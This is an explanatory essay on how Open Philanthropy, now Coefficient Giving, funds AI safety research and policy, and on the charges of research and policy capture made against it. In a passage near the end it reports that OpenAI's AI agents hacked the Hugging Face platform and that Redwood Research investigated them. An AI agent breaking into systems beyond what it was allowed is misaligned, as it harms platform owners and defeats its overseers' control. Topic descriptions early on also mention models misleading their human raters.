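| Adversarial machine learning | How reliably models keep to their safety rules, and how to improve this | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | When models might mislead people, and how to prevent it | 2 | 3 | 0 |
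| Model transparency | Using a model's internal workings to predict, monitor or change its behaviour | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | Grounds for trusting a model without understanding all its details | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | Clearer thinking about the risks, and new ideas for superintelligence | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 8 | 10 | 3 |

Six of the eight favoured topics are in the first two clusters, which consist mostly of experiments on language models. The topics facing a high bar were more transparent designs for AI systems, conceptual work on the risks, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. That high bar is hard to reconcile with the second scenario, in which existing methods may all fail. The reason is probably that an experiment on a current model can produce results within a two-year grant, and an evaluator can check them, whereas it is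 hard to tell a good new theory of alignment from a bad one. But a funder that reasons this way will come to favour work it can assess. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list as a whole was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and did not present it as a ranking by objective importance.

### Influence on the research agenda

The list came with a guide that Open Philanthropy described as "opinionated". It offered about a hundred example projects, and staff invited readers to comment on their priorities. Jake Mendel, a programme officer on the technical team, wrote in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) that grantmakers "don't just evaluate proposals; we elicit them". He spent most of his working time getting better proposals by writing calls for them, pitching topics to promising researchers and steering applicants towards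 more ambitious plans. One researcher asked for $10,000 of computing. After several conversations with Mendel, the researcher and a collaborator received $1 million, and they later founded a company that uses formal proofs to check software.

A colleague who replied to the post thought that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in theory and in interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, because the colleague knew those areas much less well. The team had only three grant investigators, so a single hire could decide whether a line of research got much money. A critic who had talked to the funder three times replied that it was capable of backing work on the hardest parts of alignment but mostly did not, because few of its grantmakers understood them in detail. The two disagreed about how well the team was doing, but both thought its expertise determined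 what it funded.

This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy influences which problems researchers propose to study, but much weaker evidence that it influences their conclusions, which is the more serious part of the charge of research capture. Most of the topics are open questions, and some allow a reassuring answer. One topic is how often models trick their human raters in practice and how much it matters, and a researcher who found that it hardly ever happened would have done the research Open Philanthropy requested.

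The list also cannot show how many applicants changed their research direction. Someone who already studied transparency could have picked the closest heading, and Open Philanthropy expected to fund some work outside the listed topics. Counting papers on starred and unstarred topics before and after February 2025 would give a rough idea, although a starred topic might also grow because it was promising, which is presumably why staff starred it.

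According to Coefficient Giving, Berger later warned colleagues about a "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees "almost like subcontractors". A request for proposals with 21 topics and a hundred sample projects carries some of that risk.

### Results, and the change since 2016

Technical safety giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving attributed part of the increase to the request. Staff made more than 200 grants in 2025, some of them outside the request. Berger did not say how much was spent through the request, how many applications it received or what share went to universities. Outsiders cannot tell whether the increase came from more good proposals or lower standards. Mendel thought the spread of impact per dollar had stayed about the same as the grants tripled, but Mendel helped choose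 them.

The average grant in 2025 was under $800,000, and the typical one was probably smaller, since a few large grants can raise an average. Grants of about that size suit a university lab, and some of the money went to labs. Huan Sun, an associate professor of computer science at Ohio State University, won two grants through the request for proposals, according to a September 2025 notice from the university's College of Engineering that Granted AI reposted.

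Open Philanthropy's reasoning had changed a great deal since 2016. Karnofsky had then argued from a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and had been willing to fund work that might prove useless so long as the field grew. By 2025 Open Philanthropy was preparing for AI that might do most knowledge work within a few years. Its staff had also concluded that the field now had useful lines of research and mainly lacked money and people. That conclusion justifies the request's list of topics, whereas in 2017 Open Philanthropy had wanted Bengio's students to explore freely because the area was so new.

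Slow growth also looks less attractive on a short timeline. A student who started a five-year fellowship in 2018 would have finished in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. One who starts in autumn 2026 will finish in 2031, which may be too late to matter in the scenario that worries the funder most. Dewey had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that doctoral students were among the best investments even if AI came early, because they already had many of the skills and could start on the problems immediately. His argument is stronger if "early" means 20 years than if it means three. The 2025 request still supported field-building by offering start-up money for labs, which is mostly useful if AI arrives late enough for new professors to spend several years filling their labs with students.

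### Whether AI safety is still neglected

In 2017 there were few other funders, so Dewey could say "Neglectedness still looks really high". By 2026 there were several. The Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has £27 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this, which its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives as $7.5 million. An industry-backed fund gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The research nonprofit FAR.AI raised over $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and others, according to its *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

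Coefficient Giving is much larger than any of these. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year. In August alone it committed $352 million, nearly ten times the budget of the Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving defines neglectedness as how little philanthropic money a problem receives. By that definition, AI safety is far less neglected than it was in 2016, mainly because of Coefficient Giving's own funding.

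The case for another grant depends on whether good work still lacks funding. UK AISI reported that the Alignment Project's first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and produced 60 grantees. Reviewers had shortlisted only 101 proposals, so roughly three in five of those got funding, and the shortage of money seems less severe than the number of applications suggests. Coefficient Giving thinks there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and names its own staff time as the main limit on what it can achieve. It also expects to keep rejecting good proposals in favour of its most important bets. People to do the work and grantmakers now seem scarcer than money, at least for work that an established funder already recognises as good.

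Coefficient Giving increasingly looks for neglect in particular problems, which is a more defensible use of the word. Its technical team still assesses projects for importance, neglectedness and tractability, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a description of placements with the team. In September 2026 it launched a call for people to found new AI safety initiatives. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) appeals to them with "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Many problems can fit that description even in a field with a billion dollars a year. But the claim is harder for outsiders to check than the 2016 one, because anyone could count the institutes then, while a list of unowned problems depends on who draws it up.

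### Universities and independent organisations

The largest grants of 2026 went to organisations outside universities. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June, announced a $160 million commitment in July, which Berger called "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The same sum would have paid for about 120 grants the size of Liang's first. Redwood Research, a technical lab, was recommended for more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, for $68 million over three.

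Resolution works on the kind of rigorous, theory-led alignment research that the 2025 request linked to superintelligence. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* puts the base grant at $108 million, with another $52 million if hiring succeeds and the computing is needed. Resolution argues that relevant research in universities and small nonprofits moves "at academic speed", while AI companies move much faster. It plans to pay well above academic norms and use AI to automate part of the research. According to Resolution, one founder, Daniel Murfet, had earlier given up a tenured post to work on alignment, and others came from the UK AISI team that ran the Alignment Project. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

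New organisations faced a higher bar than other applicants in the 2025 request. Within 18 months, by September 2026, Coefficient Giving considered it part of its job to help create organisations that ought to exist, and it particularly hoped to attract founders from the leading AI companies. Its reasons included shorter timelines and a possible wave of new donors.

None of this proves that universities are getting less money. If they had received 40% of technical grants in 2024 and only 20% in 2025 (both figures are invented), their total would still have risen from about $18 million to $31 million. Some grants to nonprofits also reach academics. FAR.AI used a $12 million Open Philanthropy grant to support academics and independent researchers, including one at Berkeley, according to its page *Grantmaking*, and Resolution has a small budget for outside research. Coefficient Giving also approved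 $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. However, the growth in the largest grants is clearly outside universities, and the argument for speed would favour independent organisations even if universities were doing excellent work.

The move also makes a grantee more dependent on its funder. In 2017 Open Philanthropy noted that Bengio's institute was already fairly well funded. A tenured professor also keeps their job when a grant runs out. Resolution is starting with Coefficient Giving as its only funder. It hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to raise money from several sources later.

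## Accusations of capture and how the funder has answered

Critics have worried for years about the influence of Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, although few organisations depend on it as completely as Resolution does. Some accuse it of policy capture, meaning that its money leads government to favour the funder's priorities or AI companies close to it. Others accuse it of research capture, in which dependence on one funder shapes the questions academics ask and the answers they favour. Both groups also point to the funder's financial and family ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

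### Fellows in Congress

The best-known accusation of policy capture is Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had in effect created in 2022. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Three senators who were leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had recently proposed requiring companies to have a government licence to work on advanced AI.

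American law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people working in government. Tim Stretton of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight argued that fellows should still avoid subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to hide who was behind the fellowships.

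Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that Horizon's founders had worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own organisation. Even then, he said, Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training ...". Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct them to particular offices. Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview.

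These accounts can all be true, because a fellowship that advertises an interest in catastrophe will attract people who share it without anyone needing to screen them. Levine's reply covers control over individual fellows, but Open Philanthropy had already exercised most of its influence by deciding what kind of fellowship to fund. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

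The sums were small by Washington standards. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. That is 23 times the initial budget for the fellows. But unlike lobbyists, who have to ask for meetings, fellows work in the office and may help to draft bills. Zwetsloot said he would prefer government to have enough experts of its own.

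### The argument over licensing

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to existential danger would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy in systems already on sale. She also argued that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench the leading firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden those firms and so give an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers building less dangerous systems.

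Raji and Levine were describing different competitors. A start-up with a modest product would never need the licence and would gain in the way Levine described. A start-up that hoped to overtake OpenAI would need it, and would find the cost harder to bear than a larger firm would. If compliance cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 1% of a $2 billion budget but 20% of a $100 million one. Licensing could therefore help small firms and still protect the largest from new rivals.

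The companies did not agree on licensing either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Open Philanthropy had close personal ties to Anthropic, so Clark's position counts against the simplest version of the charge, that grantees promote whatever the funder's friends want.

The accusation is harder to dismiss in the case of RAND, a large think tank. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million for work on AI risk, to spend at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny, who had earlier founded CSET. That month a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, emailed a licensing proposal to several people outside RAND. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the document was not final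 and that its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions.

The timing is equally consistent with Open Philanthropy buying advocacy and with it choosing people who already held these views, as most foundations do. In the second case, the money need not change anyone's mind, but it still gives one side of the debate more staff and access. Raji thought the civil society groups on her side were badly outmatched. Karnofsky himself had worried in 2016 that paying people to think about misuse might lead to premature regulation.

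Luke Muehlhauser, who led the AI policy grantmaking, gave a fuller account in late 2024. He said that his team spent almost no time promoting particular policies and that its grantees often disagreed, sometimes advocating nearly opposite ones. Some grantees proposed rules that almost every leading AI company seemed to oppose. But he also said that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, and that his team took such proposals to other donors. He thought good proposals of this kind were scarcer than money. Even so, this is a documented case in which a donor's preferences limited how Open Philanthropy could use its main source of funds.

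### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wanted as little regulation as possible, whereas Raji wanted more regulation of existing AI. In November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he described as a $1 billion campaign by effective altruist donors, according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He cited polls in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI would do more good than harm, compared with only 39% in the United States.

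The polls are poor evidence that donors manufactured public distrust of AI, because China and the United States differ in far more than their AI safety donors. A comparison with rich democracies where these donors spend little would be more useful. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, also pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. If donors had manufactured the distrust, we would expect the public to worry about the dangers the donors emphasise.

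Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk from AI. She traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, including Moskovitz, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Open Philanthropy was "by far" the largest donor.

Her $1 billion total is plausible, since Coefficient Giving's own figures for technical safety, security and field-building add up to $519 million for 2024 and 2025 alone. But the total covers research on the risk as well as campaigning about it, so it can include money for university labs. Shared donors and similar language also do not prove that hundreds of groups are coordinating.

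Open Philanthropy replied that it saw enormous potential in AI as well as unprecedented risks, and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. This answers the suggestion that it is hostile to technology, but Open Philanthropy did not say how much of the money pays for advocacy and media, which was the substance of Sacks's complaint. A breakdown of grants by research, training, advocacy and journalism would have been a better answer.

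### Research capture

Scholarly critics are less concerned with what any one grant buys. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. In their introduction, they describe a hypothetical student who reads *Superintelligence* in a university club, picks a career to reduce AI risk, joins an AI company and keeps up with research through the community's forums. When most of a field has followed that route, its members will tend to find the same arguments convincing, even if no funder asks them to.

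Money matters in Ahmed and colleagues' account, but the introduction's main example is Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, which collapsed in 2022. They say the community was "still going strong" afterwards. This suggests that its beliefs do not depend on any single donor, although Open Philanthropy was still paying for much of the work.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on a study to warn of a monoculture, in which a close-knit group relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes that researchers publish their materials so outsiders can check their claims. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that AI safety researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem escaped academia's faults but may have lost some of its strengths. Coefficient Giving's largest recent grants, which went to organisations outside universities,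 could make this insularity worse.

However, academics who turn down this money do not necessarily become independent. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what mainstream computer science publications can say. For many machine learning researchers, the realistic alternative to a foundation grant is company money. A fair assessment would ask whether Open Philanthropy narrows research more than the funding it replaces does.

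Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy was uncertain how large the risk was, which dangers mattered most and when they might arrive, so it had spent mostly on training people and on basic research. He also said it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with major premises of its work, including some who doubted that AI could cause a global catastrophe. If that is accurate, agreement cannot have been required for a grant. It could still have been an advantage, and the number of dissenters funded does not show how often others were turned down.

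In 2023 Open Philanthropy also ran a contest for essays that might change its views on AI timelines and risk. It drew 135 entries, according to *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a report on a forecasting tournament that it had not specifically funded. Schukraft, who helped to run the contest, said the winning essays were more sceptical of AI risk than Open Philanthropy was, but had not changed the judges' views much. The essays may have been unpersuasive, or the judges hard to persuade. Either way, Open Philanthropy was willing to reward criticism, which is to its credit given Karnofsky's early worry about an echo chamber.

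Open Philanthropy does not appear to have replied directly to the charge about academic independence, or to have said what protects a professor whose results it dislikes. It came closest in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which argued that more funders would make the field more resilient and allow it to explore more research directions. That concedes part of the criticism, because it implies that reliance on one funder has been closing off some directions, as one would expect from the 2025 list of favoured topics.

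### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI. Daniela Amodei is now Anthropic's president, and Dario is its chief executive. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and by October 2023 Muehlhauser was one of its four directors. Moskovitz also had a business link to OpenAI through Altman, who had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016.

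Levine told Politico that the OpenAI grant supported safety work and bought no equity, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He called it "misguided" to think that money motivated the organisation, its funders or its grantees. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

*One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article from 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it, according to Levine, who declined to name the nonprofit. The stake would by then have been worth billions of dollars. Moskovitz said they had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

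In a broad attack on what he calls the "Anthropic Network", Bass (2026) says that Good Ventures Foundation holds the Anthropic stake, which he values at more than $7.7 billion and describes as most of the foundation's portfolio. The latest tax filing listed on ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* covers the year to June 2024, before the transfer, so it can't be used to check his claim. It shows total assets of $7.94 billion. If Bass is right about the stake and the other assets have kept their 2024 value, Anthropic shares would now be about half of the portfolio. A filing for the year to June 2025 should show whether the foundation received them.

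The transfer did not change the personal ties. Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei and later went to work at Anthropic. Wikipedia's article on Coefficient Giving, in a version written after the name change, still lists him as one of its five directors. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a portion worth $112 billion at the flotation price. The remaining 20% would be worth $28 billion, or $4 billion each if they held equal shares. None of this shows that Karnofsky has favoured Anthropic. But if he is still a director, the public needs to know whether he takes part in decisions that affect the company, and an assurance about Moskovitz and Tuna's profits does not answer that.

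### Grant budgets and AI share prices

Donors who will not profit personally from their shares can still need the price to stay high. A foundation's budget is roughly its assets multiplied by the fraction it spends each year. If many of those assets are Anthropic stock, a rule that halves Anthropic's value also reduces the money available for grants, including grants to people who proposed the rule. Moskovitz's promise to redirect his returns into philanthropy removed his personal gain but tied the grant budget to Anthropic's value.

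The new wealth could make the link much stronger. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger forecast about $40 billion a year in new giving if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. He was using an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the listings would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Donors who spent 10% of that each year would give $37 billion. Geneva Global doubts, in *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, that they will spend so fast. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% a year.

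The table applies both rates to Ransohoff's estimate and to the same assets after an 80% fall in value. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) uses an 80% fall as an example of an AI crash.

| Philanthropic assets | Giving at 10% a year | Giving at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| $370 billion | $37 billion | $18.5 billion |
| $74 billion, after an 80% fall | $7.4 billion | $3.7 billion |

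Only part of this money would reach Coefficient Giving. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much, and added, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. In 2025 about a fifth of Coefficient Giving's funding came from people other than Moskovitz and Tuna. An increase in that share would not necessarily make the funder more independent, because if the growth comes mainly from Anthropic's staff, its budget will depend more on Anthropic's share price.

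In *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Stan (2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. The nonprofit is Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in after its AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Berger says organisations like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy. In future, such an organisation could investigate one AI company with money from a rival's shares.

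A commenter on Chen's questions suggested that the dependence may be harmless, since safety funding would be worth much less if AI stalled. That is a reasonable answer to the worry that money will run out, but it does not address the worry about independence, which is greatest while the shares are rising and donors have the most to lose. Moskovitz has publicly called for a slowdown, which would probably reduce the value of the stake, and this is some evidence that he has not stayed silent to protect the money.

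### How to test for distortion

Most of this evidence concerns motive and opportunity. To show that the funder's money distorts research, researchers would have to compare what people study and conclude with and without it. Medical researchers have long made this comparison for drug trials, and have found that trials sponsored by a manufacturer favour its product more often than other trials do.

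As with CHAI's students, it would be fairer to compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, over several years. Open Philanthropy chose people whose interests already matched its own, so comparing grantees with everyone else would mislead. Readers who did not know who had received money would classify each paper by topic and by how serious a danger it described. If the groups were alike beforehand and later differed only in topic, the funder would be steering the agenda. If their conclusions on the same questions also diverged, the more serious charge would have real support.

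A large enough study is feasible. Suppose that 30% of the unfunded researchers and 45% of the funded ones concluded that a particular danger was serious (both figures are invented). The study would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Coefficient Giving's technical team made more than 200 grants in 2025, but only some of those would be close decisions, so the study would have to combine data from several years. Detecting a smaller difference would require a much larger sample.

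A similar method could test the charge about Congress. Researchers could compare the bills and hearings of offices that hosted a Horizon fellow with those of offices that asked for one but did not get one, before and after the placements. This would help separate the fellows' influence from the interest that led an office to want a fellow.

Studies like these may exist, but neither Levine nor Muehlhauser cited one in his replies. Ahmed and colleagues aimed to describe a culture, not to measure a funder's effect. Outsiders can already compare the published work of grantees and other researchers. The better comparison requires the names and scores of rejected applicants, which Coefficient Giving could share confidentially with researchers it does not fund.
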